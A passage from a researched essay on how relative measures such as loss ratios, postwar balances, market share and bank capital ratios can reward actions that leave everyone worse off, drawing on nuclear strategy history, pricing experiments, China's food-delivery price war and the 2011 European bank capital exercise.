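The gap follows from Taylor and Brown's equations. A point of enemy worth counts as much as one point of friendly worth when the commander is scored on the difference, but as much as about 43 points in this example when the score is the ratio, because the weight equals the ratio. Dinkelbach's method puts the same changing weight on rivals' holdings. A commander scored on the ratio therefore stops giving priority to the attackers' safety almost three and a half minutes earlier than one scored on the difference. Even an extremely high ratio would extend the final phase only slightly, to 11.55 minutes.

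Scoring by the ratio of losses leads to a plan of the same general shape, but the timing also depends on the initial size of the forces. Taylor and Brown found the timing too hard to calculate for the example with unequal values. Other analysts had called the difference and the ratio of losses "almost equivalent" as scores. Taylor and Brown found that this holds exactly when the commander values defenders by the damage they do, but not otherwise.

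Adding up local force ratios changes the plan much more, because the total is highest when the guns fire at one group for the entire 30 minutes and leave the other alone. Suppose that in each of two places 100 attackers face 40 defenders, and the guns have time to halve one group twice or each group once. If we ignore the attackers' losses, halving both groups gives two ratios of 5, for a total of 10, and leaves 40 defenders. Halving one group twice gives ratios of 10 and 2.5, for a higher total of 12.5, but leaves 50 defenders.

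That may be sensible if the aim is to break through in one place. Taylor and Brown conclude that the choice between a local and an overall advantage matters more than the choice between ratio and difference. They assume the commander knows every force level and rate exactly. A real commander might fire at both groups just to make them take cover, or to avoid revealing where the main attack will come. They compared only the plans and didn't calculate how many more soldiers would die if a commander used the wrong one.

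### What it means to win a nuclear war

In these battle models, the losses are soldiers and their country survives. A nuclear war could destroy most of both countries, so it matters much more whether a planner compares the country's postwar position with the enemy's or with its own position before the war.

In a January 1956 *Foreign Affairs* article, Paul Nitze, a former head of policy planning at the US State Department, used "win" to compare the two adversaries' positions after the war. He wrote that one side could win decisively in this sense, and that a small imbalance at the start "could grow rapidly into a decisive imbalance as the war progressed". Michael Krepon quotes the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?* An initial imbalance also grows in Lanchester's model, although the square law doesn't fit nuclear weapons, since one warhead can destroy many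 targets at once.

Less than two years earlier, Nitze had instead compared the outcome of a war with the situation before it. The biography *America's Cold Warrior* describes a letter of July 1954 in which he argued against starting a preventive war with the Soviet Union. He expected a first strike to damage at most 50% to 75% of Soviet cities, and at least 150 atomic weapons to reach targets in the United States in return. He asked whether this would be better than the present situation, and clearly thought it would not. The United States might well have come out ahead of the Soviet Union, but it would have been far worse off than before.

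According to Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon*, RAND Corporation analysts proposed that the United States avoid attacking Soviet cities at the start of a war. General Thomas Power, who led the US Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964, asked them why they were so concerned with saving Russian lives. He told them that if "two Americans and one Russian" were left at the end of the war, America would have won.

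The United States had about 180 million people at the time and the Soviet Union about 210 million. Power's outcome, in which two Americans and one Russian survive, would raise the ratio of Americans to Russians from 0.86 to 2 and the difference from minus 30 million to plus one. By both measures, the United States would be better off. Kaufmann's reply adds an absolute condition, that enough people survive for the country to continue.

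In January 1974 President Nixon approved National Security Decision Memorandum 242, which combined relative and absolute aims in its guidance for a nuclear war that escalated out of control. Planners were to destroy the political, economic and military resources that the enemy would need for postwar power and influence and for an early recovery as a major power. They were also to limit damage to the resources on which American and allied power depended, and to keep some nuclear weapons in reserve for protection and coercion. Destroying enemy resources is a relative aim in effect, while limiting damage is an absolute one, at least for the United States and its allies. The memorandum gave no rule for weighing these two aims against each other, so planners still had to decide how much extra damage at home to accept in order to slow a Soviet recovery.

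Soviet analysts also relied on ratios, at least to judge the balance before a war. Levy (1992), in *Soviet Strategic Nuclear Measures of Effectiveness*, identified four measures in Soviet military writing, all versions of what Soviet officers called the correlation of forces. The simplest was the ratio of the two sides' numbers of similar weapons. The others adjusted for explosive power, for the quality of the launchers, or for the damage the weapons could do to particular targets. Levy thought the last was probably the main measure by then, and that the simple count remained common because it was easy and familiar. She cautions that nobody in the West knew exactly which tools the Soviet General Staff used. All four measures compare the two sides' capacity to do damage, so a country could score well on any of them and still have no prospect of surviving a war.

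### Damage difference against damage ratio

Donelson (1975), in *An Aggregated Model of a Two-Sided Nuclear War*, compared two scores for a nuclear attack. In the model, one country strikes first and divides its warheads between the other's economy and its missile launchers. The other country then fires all its remaining warheads at the attacker's economy. The first warheads aimed at an economy do the most damage because they hit the most valuable targets. In the data Donelson used for the United States, the first 100 one-megaton warheads destroy 17% of the economy, 1,000 destroy 52% and 3,000 destroy 77%. Warheads aimed at launchers do no economic damage, but they reduce the retaliation.

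An attack can be scored by the damage to the defender's economy minus the damage to the attacker's, or by the first amount divided by the second, which is an exchange ratio measured in money instead of soldiers. Donelson preferred the difference because it equals the change in the gap between the two economies. If the gap moves against the attacker, the attacker has evidently lost. He also pointed out that the relative size of the two economies doesn't affect which plan is best under the ratio. If the defender's economy were twice as large, the ratio would double for every possible attack, and their ranking would stay the same.

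In Donelson's main example, the Soviet Union strikes first with 3,000 warheads. Its economy produces $500 billion a year and the American economy $878 billion. The United States has 2,100 launchers with five warheads each. Soviet warheads aren't accurate enough to destroy many of these, so the plan with the highest damage difference aims all 3,000 at the economy. The results are approximately as follows:

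| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet economy | $500 billion | $80 billion |
| American economy | $878 billion | $272 billion |
| Total | $1,378 billion | $352 billion |
| Soviet economy minus American | −$378 billion | −$190 billion |
| Soviet economy divided by American | 0.57 | 0.29 |

The Soviet Union loses 84% of its economy and the United States loses 69%. Donelson's difference score for the attack is $187.9 billion, because the Soviet Union has closed half of the gap between the two economies. His model assumes that the Soviet Union has decided to strike, so he doesn't compare the attack with peace. But if neither side attacked, there would be no damage and the score would be zero, so a Soviet planner who took the score literally would prefer the war.

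The ratio of surviving economies makes the attack look unsuccessful, since the Soviet economy falls from more than half the size of the American one to less than a third. The United States loses about $1.44 for each dollar the Soviet Union loses. Any American loss above $1 narrows the gap between the economies, but the loss would have to reach $1.76 to keep the ratio at 0.57. Donelson's own ratio, which divides American damage by Soviet damage, is 1.44 and so, like the gap, makes the attack look successful.

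Using the difference between the two sides therefore doesn't fix the flaw in share and ratio measures. An actor that starts behind can still improve its score by destroying almost everything on both sides, as long as the side that is ahead loses more in absolute terms. The Soviet Union gains in this example only because the United States starts with a much larger economy. If the two economies had been the same size, losing 84% to destroy 69% would have scored well below zero.

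Donelson also ran cases with two equal economies. The difference scores below are in percentage points of one country's economy:

| Attacker's arsenal | Attacker's economy destroyed | Defender's economy destroyed | Difference score | Ratio of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 warheads, medium accuracy | 82% | 69% | −13 | 0.58 |
| 5,000 warheads, medium accuracy | 67% | 69% | +2 | 1.06 |
| 5,000 warheads, high accuracy | 56% | 72% | +16 | 1.57 |
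| 5,000 warheads, high accuracy, but the defender launches on warning | 84% | 83% | −1 | 0.94 |

In the second and third rows, the attacker uses 2,100 of its 5,000 warheads on launchers, so it suffers less damage. In the third row, its difference score is 16 and its ratio rises from 1 to 1.57, so the war is a success by both measures even though it has destroyed 64% of the two economies combined.

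In the last row, the defender fires its missiles before the attacker's warheads can reach them. Donelson models this by assuming that only 30% of the warheads aimed at launchers work. It then makes sense for the attacker to aim everything at the defender's economy, and the result is much worse for both countries. He concludes that the policy improves deterrence but increases the damage if war happens anyway. An attacker that cared about its own economy would find any of these wars terrible. An attacker scored on difference would avoid the last one only because its score is slightly below zero, and losing 84% of its economy would not matter to it.

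These figures are only illustrations. Donelson had no unclassified data, so the damage estimates for the Soviet economy were a guess. The model covers only economic output and leaves out deaths, fallout and the collapse of food supplies. Including these would make the outcomes worse in absolute terms, but would barely change a difference score if they affected both sides about equally.

### The case for comparing positions after the war

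Relative strength still matters in war. A country with 50 tanks whose neighbour has 10 is safer than one with 100 tanks whose neighbour has 200. Military power is largely the ability to overcome an opponent, so a purely absolute measure would leave out much of what armies are for.

Nitze wrote that the victor in a nuclear war could give the loser orders, which the loser would have to obey or "face complete chaos or extinction", and that the victor would then organise what was left of the world. If he was right, a country with a tenth of its former strength could be secure if its enemy had nothing left, while a country with half its strength could be occupied by a stronger enemy. Relative strength would then determine much of what the survivors cared about in absolute terms, including whether they governed themselves.

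However, this argument holds only if the victor has enough left to enforce its orders, and it covers only two countries. If, in Donelson's example, the rest of the world had an undamaged economy of $1,000 billion, the war would cut the Soviet share of the three economies from 21% to 6% and the American share from 37% to 20%. A country that concentrated on beating its main enemy might leave a neutral country able to give the orders.

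The prospect of winning can also affect bargaining long before any war. In the same 1956 article, as quoted in *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze compared atomic weapons to queens in chess. A queen might never take a piece, but its position could still decide which side could safely advance a pawn. A government that expects to come out of a nuclear war worse than its opponent may back down in smaller disputes. On this view, a country should want a favourable projected postwar balance so that it never has to fight the war.

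Deterrence is another reason. If Soviet leaders judged wars by who would dominate afterwards, the threat of enormous damage alone might not have deterred them. A plan to hold back their recovery, as in the 1974 guidance, would have threatened something they cared about, even if American leaders didn't judge wars this way. If both sides judged the outcome only by their share, threats of mutual destruction would fail for the reasons given earlier.

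An opponent can also seek a better postwar balance. Krepon's Arms Control Wonk article describes the pursuit of war-winning forces as endless and dangerous, because the Soviet Union could respond by adding warheads and making its missiles harder to hit. Planners came to think they needed at least 10,000 weapons to win, or at least not lose. The Nixon administration settled for "sufficiency" instead of victory, and in 1972 agreed to limit missile defences and, for the first time, offensive forces. Nitze himself had written in 1954 that most of the world's peoples would take little interest in whether America could destroy the Russians "a little more thoroughly" than the Russians could destroy America.

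### A cost that permits recovery

In their 1980 article *Victory Is Possible*, Colin Gray and Keith Payne argued that the United States should plan to defeat the Soviet Union "at a cost that would not prohibit U.S. recovery". Defeating the enemy is a relative aim, but the requirement of recovery sets a minimum for the country's own condition, whatever happens to the enemy. Krepon writes that they put the limit at 100 million American deaths. They also thought that defences combined with strikes on Soviet forces could keep casualties to about 20 million.

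The United States had about 226 million people in 1980, so that floor would have required about 126 million survivors. Power's two Americans would fall far short of it. A Soviet version of the rule would probably also have excluded the attack in Donelson's example, unless Soviet leaders believed that a country could recover from losing 84% of its economy.

A floor does not limit losses above it. Suppose two plans both meet the floor, but 20 million Americans would die under the first and 90 million under the second, while the Soviet Union would keep half its strength under the first and a tenth under the second. A planner who then looks only at the ratio of surviving strength would choose the second plan, because it would reduce the surviving share of the US population from 91% to about 60% but cut surviving Soviet strength to a fifth of what it would be under the first. The extra 70 million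 deaths would count only through their effect on the ratio.

Planners would also have to apply the floor to a forecast. No two heavily armed countries have fought a nuclear war, so any estimate of deaths or of the chances of recovery would be very uncertain. If a plan expected to cause 90 million deaths actually caused 130 million, the country would find out only after it had used its weapons. Gray and Payne's condition would therefore offer real protection only with a wide margin for error, and widening that margin would rule out more of the plans expected to bring victory.

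## Market share as a business goal

Many managers think of competition as a kind of war, and set targets for market share to measure how well they are doing against their rivals. A firm can meet such a target while profits, and sometimes sales, fall across the whole market. It can do this by selling below cost, raising its rivals' costs, or attacking them in ways that put customers off the product altogether.

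### Gaining share in a worse market

Whether a price cut raises a firm's share depends on what the firm is measuring its share of. Suppose two firms each sell 50 units at $10, and each unit costs $6 to make. The first firm then cuts its price, while the second stays at $10:

| First firm's price | Units sold by each | First firm's share of units | Share of revenue | Share of profit | Total revenue | Total profit |
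|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50 and 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | $1,000 | $400 |
| $7 | 70 and 40 | 64% | 55% | 30% | $890 | $230 |
| $5 | 80 and 35 | 70% | 53% | negative | $750 | $60 |

The first firm's share of units is largest at a price of $5, its share of revenue at $7 and its share of profit at $10. At $5 it loses a dollar on every sale, but it still has a larger share of both units and revenue than it started with. A manager with a target for unit share therefore has a reason to keep cutting the price, even below cost. A target for revenue share discourages the deepest cuts, but not the cut to $7, which costs the firm most of its profit.

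Share of profit stops making sense once a firm loses money. At a price of $5, the first firm loses $80 and the second earns $140, so the second firm's share of the $60 total is 233%. If the firms instead lost $80 and $20, the firm that lost more would have an 80% share.

Selling below cost can be profitable if the rival gives up and the firm can then charge enough to recover its losses. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out that raising rivals' costs can work better. For example, a firm might tie up a scarce input or lobby for a regulation that is harder for its rivals to follow. This can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals stay in the market.

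In the earlier market, where the price is 120 − Q, two profit-seeking firms without costs each produce 40 units and earn 1,600. If a new regulation adds 6 to the first firm's cost per unit and 24 to the second's, the first firm produces 44 units and the second produces 26 in the new equilibrium. The first firm's profit rises to 1,936, but combined profit falls from 3,200 to 2,612. Buyers also lose, because the price rises from 40 to 50.

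A firm that wants profit would support this regulation only if its own costs rose by less than half as much as its rival's, while one that wants market share would support it as long as its own costs rose by less than its rival's. For example, if the regulation added 18 to the first firm's costs, that firm's profit would fall to 1,296, but its share of sales would rise from 50% to 54.5%.

China's market regulator raised a similar concern when Meituan, the country's largest food-delivery company, sought to buy Maiyatian, a service that connects merchants with independent couriers. The regulator warned that the deal could make other platforms' deliveries less reliable and make it harder for new competitors to enter the market, according to *市场监管总局谈“美团收购麦芽田股权案”* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

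A firm can also gain share by driving customers away from the whole product, as the invented firm did with its scare campaign. Real firms may do this by accident when they attack each other. *Dishing the dirt* (Feng, 2026) describes allegations in Chinese official media that Meituan paid merchants to expose a rival platform's practices, while Meituan faced similar complaints itself. People who hear enough such accusations might stop ordering from any platform.

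### Giving up profit to hurt a competitor

Armstrong and Collopy (1996), in *Competitor Orientation*, tested whether people would give up profit to do better than a competitor. They gave short business problems to 1,016 people, mostly MBA students with work experience. In the basic problem, each person played the marketing manager of an invented company and chose a high or low price for a new product. Everyone saw the same five-year profit forecast for their own company. Some also saw one of two forecasts for its competitor, which the researchers called "harm" and "beat":

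| Expected profit | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|
| Own company | $40 million | $80 million |
| Competitor, in "harm" | −$100 million | $40 million |
| Competitor, in "beat" | $20 million | $160 million |

Six economics and finance professors looked at the problems, and all agreed that the high price was the one that maximised profit.

In both versions, the low price costs the manager's company $40 million and the competitor $140 million, or $3.50 for every dollar the company gives up. Someone who cared only about the difference between the two profits would therefore find the low price equally attractive in both. But in "harm" the company earns more than the competitor at either price, while in "beat" it does so only at the low price.

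Only 14% of people chose the low price when they knew nothing about the competitor, compared with 34% in the "harm" version and 60% in the "beat" version. Some of them may have expected the low price to drive the competitor out and raise profits later, so Armstrong and Collopy tried several variations. One extended the forecast to 20 years. Others asked people to choose between two managers who had already used the two strategies in different regions, where all the competitors had survived. In one of these, the managers' divisions were also worth almost the same at the end, so only their past profits differed.

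| Percentage who made the less profitable choice | No information about competitor | Harm | Beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year forecast | 14% | 34% | 60% |
| Twenty-year forecast | 12% | 45% | 30% |
| Looking back over five years | – | 40% | 51% |
| Looking back over twenty years | – | 25% | 30% |
| Looking back, with equal final values | – | 52% | 34% |

Information about the competitor made people more willing to give up profit in both versions that included a comparison group. "Beat" led to more low-profit choices than "harm" in three versions and fewer in two. A wish to finish ahead therefore can't explain all the results.

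Of the 133 people who chose the low price and later explained why, 67% mentioned beating their competitors. One wrote, "I would definitely pay to harm my competitors." People with more management education also made the less profitable choice more often, with 55% of those who had taken strategic planning courses choosing it, compared with 38% of those just starting the programme. The researchers didn't assign people to these courses, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

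Armstrong and Collopy also gave some people an article promoting the "experience curve", the idea that a firm's costs fall as its total past output grows, so it should cut prices to grow faster than its rivals. Of those who read it, 59% chose the less profitable option, compared with 45% of those who didn't. A neutral description of the same idea made no difference in one test and raised the figure from 43% to 51% in another.

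The main weakness of these experiments is that the profits were imaginary, so people could hurt the competitor without losing money. Messick and Thorngate avoided this problem in a 1967 experiment that Armstrong and Collopy describe. Two players each chose black or red and earned points worth money. If both chose black, each got 8 points, and if both chose red, each got 5. If they chose differently, the one who chose red got 2 and the other got 1.

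When players saw only their own earnings, about a third chose red. When they also saw the other player's earnings, almost 90% of their last 20 choices were red. A player who chooses red when the other chooses black gives up 6 points to get a one-point lead. But red is also the better choice for anyone who expects the other player to choose it, so some of these choices were probably defensive.

### Twenty companies and their goals

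To find out whether such goals hurt real companies, Armstrong and Collopy used interviews that the economist Robert Lanzillotti had conducted at 20 large American firms, mostly between 1948 and 1951. Two raters read Lanzillotti's descriptions of the firms' pricing goals and scored each firm from 1 (aimed only for high profit) to 11 (aimed only to increase market share). Armstrong and Collopy then compared these scores with the firms' after-tax return on investment.

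Firms that cared more about market share tended to be less profitable. The correlation between the two was −0.43 from 1947 to 1955, and −0.37, −0.43 and −0.45 in the next three nine-year periods. A correlation of −1 would mean that ranking the firms by one measure exactly reversed their ranking by the other. All four firms whose only goal was profit survived until 1994. Four of the six whose only goal was market share went bankrupt or were sold because of poor performance.

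The firms' industries are an obvious alternative explanation for these differences, though Armstrong and Collopy wrote that they couldn't think of one. The profit-focused group included the chemical companies DuPont and Union Carbide, while the share-focused group included a steelmaker, a meatpacker and a grocery chain. Profit rates differ between such industries for many reasons, and the analysis didn't adjust for those differences.

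The correlation was stronger, at −0.54, in the nine years before 1947. Armstrong and Collopy argue that this rules out the explanation that firms turned to market share because they were doing badly in the 1950s. But we would also expect this result if some industries had been less profitable all along. General Motors, the most profitable firm from 1947 to 1955, aimed both to earn high profits and to maintain its market share. The comparison covers only 20 firms, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiments.

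### Later experiments and field studies

*Competitor-oriented Objectives* (Armstrong and Green, 2007) describes 12 further studies. The most informative are experiments that changed people's goals or what they knew about their competitors. In one, Keil and colleagues asked 54 employees of multinational companies to set prices in a simulated market. Those told to maximise profit earned more than those told to do their best, who tended to price aggressively to gain market share. This experiment comes closest to testing market share as a goal, although nobody was given an explicit market-share target.

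Abramson and colleagues ran a simulation in which executive MBA students had to maximise their total profit, which counted towards their course grade. They set lower prices when they could see their competitors' profits, and lower still when they could see market shares as well. This supports Armstrong and Collopy's finding that information about competitors affects decisions, this time with the students' grades at stake.

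Griffith and Rust had MBA students set prices in a game in which they could each make $20 if they all charged $1.50. They averaged only $7.19 when they played one another. Their prices were close to $1.36, the price that would maximise their lead over the other players, which suggests that they cared about winning. The low earnings alone don't show this, because a player who wanted only profit could also have had a reason to undercut the others. In a study by Marks and Albers, 240 marketing students also earned less than they could have if everyone had maximised profit. The students competed for market share with similar products and missed profitable chances to make them different.

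Arnett and Hunt gave 365 students a version of the 1996 pricing problem with four possible prices, and 56% chose to give up profit and harm their competitor. This shows that the original result can be repeated, but the profits in both studies were imaginary.

The field studies are less convincing. One adds more years of data about the same 20 companies, so it isn't independent evidence. Another covers 176 foreign market entries by 70 young American technology firms. Firms that aimed to become industry leaders were less profitable over the first three years, but that may be too soon for an ambitious investment to pay off. A study of 85 firms' products found that consumers thought less of a product's quality after its market share rose. That is a possible drawback of a larger share, whatever the firm's goal was.

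Four more studies used versions of a questionnaire that mixes the wish to beat competitors with ordinary habits such as discussing competitors' strategies. One found that firms with higher scores performed better. Armstrong and Green acknowledge that the questionnaire isn't a clean measure of firms' goals.

Armstrong and Green also report a management game, played by 51 students in four simulated industries, that Armstrong and Collopy had left out of their 1996 paper at reviewers' insistence. Firms in the most competitor-focused industry ended up worth $21.7 million on average, compared with $31.6 million to $33.8 million in the other three, but four industries are too few to show much. Armstrong and Green give the same percentages of less profitable choices, by level of education, for this game as the 1996 paper gives for its classroom problems, probably by mistake.

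### Why a larger share might be worth having

The best-known case for pursuing market share came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies), a project that collected data on hundreds of businesses. In 1975 Buzzell, Gale and Sultan reported in the *Harvard Business Review* that businesses with a market share 10 percentage points higher had, on average, a pre-tax return on investment about 5 points higher.

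A larger share might increase profit for several reasons. A firm that sells more can spread its fixed costs over more units and may learn faster how to produce them cheaply. It may get better terms from suppliers, and customers may see its popularity as a sign of quality. For some products, such as messaging services, each customer also benefits when others join. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Should You Use Market Share as a Metric?* suggests a test for these network effects: if a firm can't explain simply how customers would benefit from a more concentrated industry, its product doesn't have them.

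Later research found a smaller effect than the PIMS figures suggest. *When Does Market Share Matter?* (Edeling and Himme, 2018) combined 863 estimates from 89 studies. On average, a 1% increase in market share went with a 0.132% increase in financial performance. If a firm starts with a 20% share and a 20% return on investment, raising its share to 30% would lift its return to only about 21%. The PIMS figures imply about 25%. A 1993 meta-analysis had found an average of 0.20 instead of 0.132.

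The effect also varied a lot. Edeling and Himme found that it was weaker in the United States than in Western Europe, and weaker for firms that sell to other businesses than for those that sell to consumers. Their summary, *Why Being #1 May Not Be the Best Path to Profitability* (2018), reports that 18% of the estimates were negative. It also compares market share with customer relationships and brands, where a 1% improvement went with gains of 0.72% and 0.33% respectively. These figures don't show where a firm should spend its money, because a 1% improvement may cost much more in one area than in another.

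*Examining Why and When Market Share Drives Firm Profit* (Bhattacharya, Morgan and Rego, 2022) studied 244 American companies from 2000 to 2013 to find out where the extra profit comes from. A larger share of revenue predicted higher profit the next year, by about as much as in Edeling and Himme's analysis, but a larger share of units sold predicted almost no increase. This fits the example above, in which the first firm lost money at the price that gave it its largest share of units.

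Bhattacharya and colleagues explained about 77% of the effect of revenue share. Of the part they explained, 63% came from market power (the ability to charge more or pay suppliers less), 34% from customers' impressions of quality and only 3% from efficiency. For most companies, efficiency came from size rather than market share, although young companies and service companies became more efficient as their share grew. Profit from market power is partly a transfer from customers and suppliers, so it needn't increase the total.

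A correlation between share and profit also doesn't show that a firm should make market share its goal. A firm with a better product will usually have both a larger share and higher profits, but a share target doesn't improve the product. Bhattacharya and colleagues used several statistical methods to separate the effect of share from other causes, but they measured the share companies had, not what would happen if managers tried to increase it by any available means.

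The researchers looked at companies that appeared to "buy" market share, meaning that they cut their prices and gained share in the same year. This happened in fewer than 7% of the yearly observations. Extra share was worth less to these companies than to others. *Understanding Why and When Market Share Drives Profit* (2021), the researchers' summary for managers, advises against buying share, even in industries where share predicts profit.

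Both sets of findings can therefore be right. A larger share usually helps a little, but giving up profit to get it usually doesn't pay. The marketing researcher Byron Sharp takes this view in *The danger of chasing market share and trying to harm competitors*. He accepts share targets if the plan for reaching them increases profit, but not if the aim is to hurt competitors. A better test would give real companies profit or market-share targets at random, which none of these studies did. It would also have to track competitors' results, because one company's gain in profit can be smaller than its competitors' losses.

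### China's food-delivery price war

In 2024 Chinese customers ordered meals worth about 1.64 trillion yuan (US$229 billion) through delivery platforms. Meituan and Ele.me, which belongs to the technology company Alibaba, had about 90% of this market, according to Inside Retail's *Inside China’s food delivery price war and why regulators are intervening* (2026). JD.com, another large online retailer, entered the market in 2025 and launched a 10-billion-yuan subsidy programme that April. Alibaba's platforms responded with free orders, and Meituan followed with its own subsidies. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, in *拒絕無效內卷！美團、京東、阿里外送業務巨虧百億 中國官方啟動反壟斷調查*, reports that by July customers were placing 250 million orders a day across the platforms.

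The platforms' profits collapsed. Yicai Global's *Meituan Posts Third-Quarter Loss Amid China Consumer Subsidy Battle* reports that Meituan went from a net profit of 12.9 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2024 to a net loss of more than 18.6 billion a year later. Alibaba's operating profit for the same quarter fell from 35.2 billion yuan to 5.4 billion, according to TechNode's *China’s food delivery price war sees Meituan, Alibaba, JD.com incur $14B* (2025). JD.com's new businesses, which include food delivery, lost 15.7 billion yuan. *外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026), from the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, put the three companies' extra marketing costs at 156.8 billion yuan between April and December 2025. It estimated that the price war had cost them about 173 billion yuan in profit that year, as much as the whole industry had earned in five years at its peak.

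Meituan lost market share as well as money. The research firm Morningstar put its share of order value at 73% in 2024 and expected it to fall to about 55% by 2027, according to Outlook Business' *Meituan Posts First Loss in Nearly Three Years* (2025). Alibaba claimed a 40% share of restaurant delivery by value, but defined the market as having only two competitors. Meituan emphasized its share of more expensive meals, telling investors in November 2025 that it had two thirds of the value of orders above 15 yuan and 70% for orders above 30 yuan, as HK01's *美團料外賣虧損第三季已見底 Keeta十月在港已錄盈利 快過預期* (2025) reports. Subsidies can bring in many very cheap orders, so a platform's share of orders can be much higher than its share of revenue.

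The market grew in number of orders during the price war, but it is less clear whether its revenue grew. Meituan's total revenue for the third quarter of 2025 was 2% higher than a year earlier, but revenue in the division that includes food delivery fell by 2.8%. Researchers at Fudan University studied more than 40,000 restaurants after competition intensified in July. 鉅亨網 reports that the restaurants' orders rose by 7%, but the money they received fell by 4% and their profits by 8.9%. They therefore received about 10% less per order on average.

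Profits clearly shrank for both platforms and restaurants. Some of that money went to customers through cheaper meals, much as buyers gained in the two-firm market where managers cared only about beating each other. But restaurants funded some of the discounts. Under one promotion in Beijing, a restaurant received only 1.25 yuan for dumplings with a list price of 18 yuan, according to 央视新闻. Food-safety complaints about deliveries also rose by 35% in 2025, and more than 60% of them involved merchants selling at low, subsidised prices, so some customers who got discounts may also have got worse food.

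The platforms may have wanted market share as a means to a larger goal. Inside Retail describes food delivery as part of a contest to become the app that people use every day for shopping, groceries and local services. A company that expected to win that contest could reasonably accept heavy losses for a while. Alibaba said it would spend more on food delivery in 2026 and aim for first place, while Meituan said it might spend more to maintain its share. These statements show that share was an important target, but not how much profit either company would have permanently given up for it.

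The regulator called the platforms in for talks in May and July 2025, but the price war continued. In December, a new national standard banned platforms from passing the cost of promotions on to merchants and couriers, and in January 2026 the government opened a formal investigation of competition in the industry. In March the regulator republished an editorial calling for an end to the price war. Meituan's shares rose by almost 14% that day, and Alibaba's and JD.com's by almost 5%, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*中國官方釋出禁打補貼戰訊號 3大外送平台股價跟漲*, 2026). A truce couldn't have been good news for all three if investors had cared only about the companies' relative positions.

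*New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms* (Yin, 2026) reports that the investigators found platforms had used their financial strength to capture market share and had pressured merchants to join subsidy programmes. In June the regulator published ten draft rules for public comment. They would prohibit platforms from using massive subsidies to restrict competition, forcing merchants to join promotions, or causing food to sell below cost. Platforms would also have to disclose how much they spend on subsidies and where the money comes from. The draft would limit some of the most damaging ways of reaching a market-share target, but it doesn't prohibit a company from setting one.

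Subsidies had already begun to ease. Meituan's *Announcement of the Results for the Three and Six Months* (2026) reports an operating profit of 2.7 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, the company spent 23.4% of its revenue on sales and marketing, 12.2 percentage points less than a year earlier, yet its revenue grew by 21.6%, according to the German investor report *Meituan-Aktie* (2026). Radar Digital's *Meituan maintains profit as delivery war retreats* (2026) reports that Alibaba and JD.com also reduced their delivery losses. Meituan's third-quarter net profit was about 2.07 billion yuan, still less than a sixth of what it earned in the same quarter of 2024, before JD.com entered the market.

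## Bank capital, return on investment and relative poverty

A ratio can improve when the total shrinks, even if the ratio doesn't involve a rival. One way to test an indicator is to think of an action that would leave everyone concerned worse off and check whether the indicator would improve. Market share fails this test because a scare campaign can raise a firm's share while hurting the firm, its rivals and their customers. Total sales pass, at least for that action, because they would fall.

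The people concerned include outsiders such as a bank's borrowers. Failing the test means that the indicator wouldn't reveal the harm if someone took the harmful action, not that anyone will take it.

### Three ways to reach 10%

Suppose a bank has loans and other assets worth 100. It owes 92 to depositors and other lenders. The remaining 8 is its capital, which belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses first. A regulator now demands a ratio of capital to assets of 10%:

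| What the bank does | Assets | Debt | Capital | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 92 | 8 | 8% |
| Raises 2 from shareholders and repays debt | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Sells 20 of assets at full value and repays debt | 80 | 72 | 8 | 10% |
| Sells 40 of assets for 38 and repays debt | 60 | 54 | 6 | 10% |

The ratio is the same in the last three rows, but in the last one the bank has lost a quarter of its capital and two fifths of its assets. Selling assets at a loss raises the ratio as long as the loss per dollar of assets sold is smaller than the ratio. This bank can therefore lose up to 8 cents per dollar of assets sold without lowering its ratio.

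For a single bank, this isn't a clear failure of the test. Shareholders lose money and some borrowers lose a lender, but depositors are safer, which is the purpose of the rule, and other banks can take over the lending. In *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation*, Hanson, Kashyap and Stein (2010) accept that shrinking may be healthy when one weak bank loses business to stronger ones. They object to rules that treat raising capital and cutting assets as equally good when many banks are in trouble at once.

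If all those banks cut lending, credit becomes more expensive and firms reduce investment and employment. If they all sell the same securities instead, prices drop, and every other bank that holds them loses capital too. These sales also discourage lending, because a bank that can earn 20% by buying a security at a distressed price has little reason to make a new loan that pays much less.

Shareholders often prefer getting rid of 20 of assets to raising 2 of capital, even though raising the capital might look easier. Hanson and colleagues give the example of a bank with $2 of ordinary shares and $4 of preferred shares, whose owners are paid first. If the bank loses $3, the ordinary shares are worthless and the preferred shares have lost much of their value. Anyone who buys new ordinary shares will mainly be rescuing the preferred shareholders, a problem economists call debt overhang. Selling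 shares can also lower their price, because investors may suspect that the managers think the shares are overvalued.

### The European capital exercise

In October 2011, during Europe's government debt crisis, the European Banking Authority (EBA) announced that 61 large banks would have to reach a capital ratio of 9% by the end of June 2012. The previous minimum was 5%. The ratio was core tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, divided by risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones.

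*Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Mosk, 2018) summarises a study by Mosk, Reint Gropp, Steven Ongena and Carlo Wix that used this exercise as a natural experiment. New capital rules usually apply to every bank in an area, which leaves no unaffected banks for comparison. But the EBA selected banks in each country in order of size, starting with the largest, until they made up half of that country's banking sector. A medium-sized bank in a small country could therefore be included while a bank of the same size in a large country was not.

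The listed banks raised their capital ratios by 1.9 percentage points more than similar unlisted banks. They did it by reducing their risk-weighted assets, mainly loans to companies and retail customers. Their capital grew by 19%, but so did that of the unlisted banks, so the requirement doesn't seem to have produced any extra capital.

Lending might also have fallen because companies wanted fewer loans. To separate the two explanations, the researchers used data on large loans made jointly by several banks, and the fact that many firms borrow from more than one bank. The listed banks cut their supply of these loans by 17 percentage points relative to the others.

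Firms that had relied heavily on the listed banks then grew more slowly than firms that hadn't, by 4 percentage points for assets, 6 for investment and 5 for sales. The effect came from firms without a stock market listing, which have fewer other ways to raise money.

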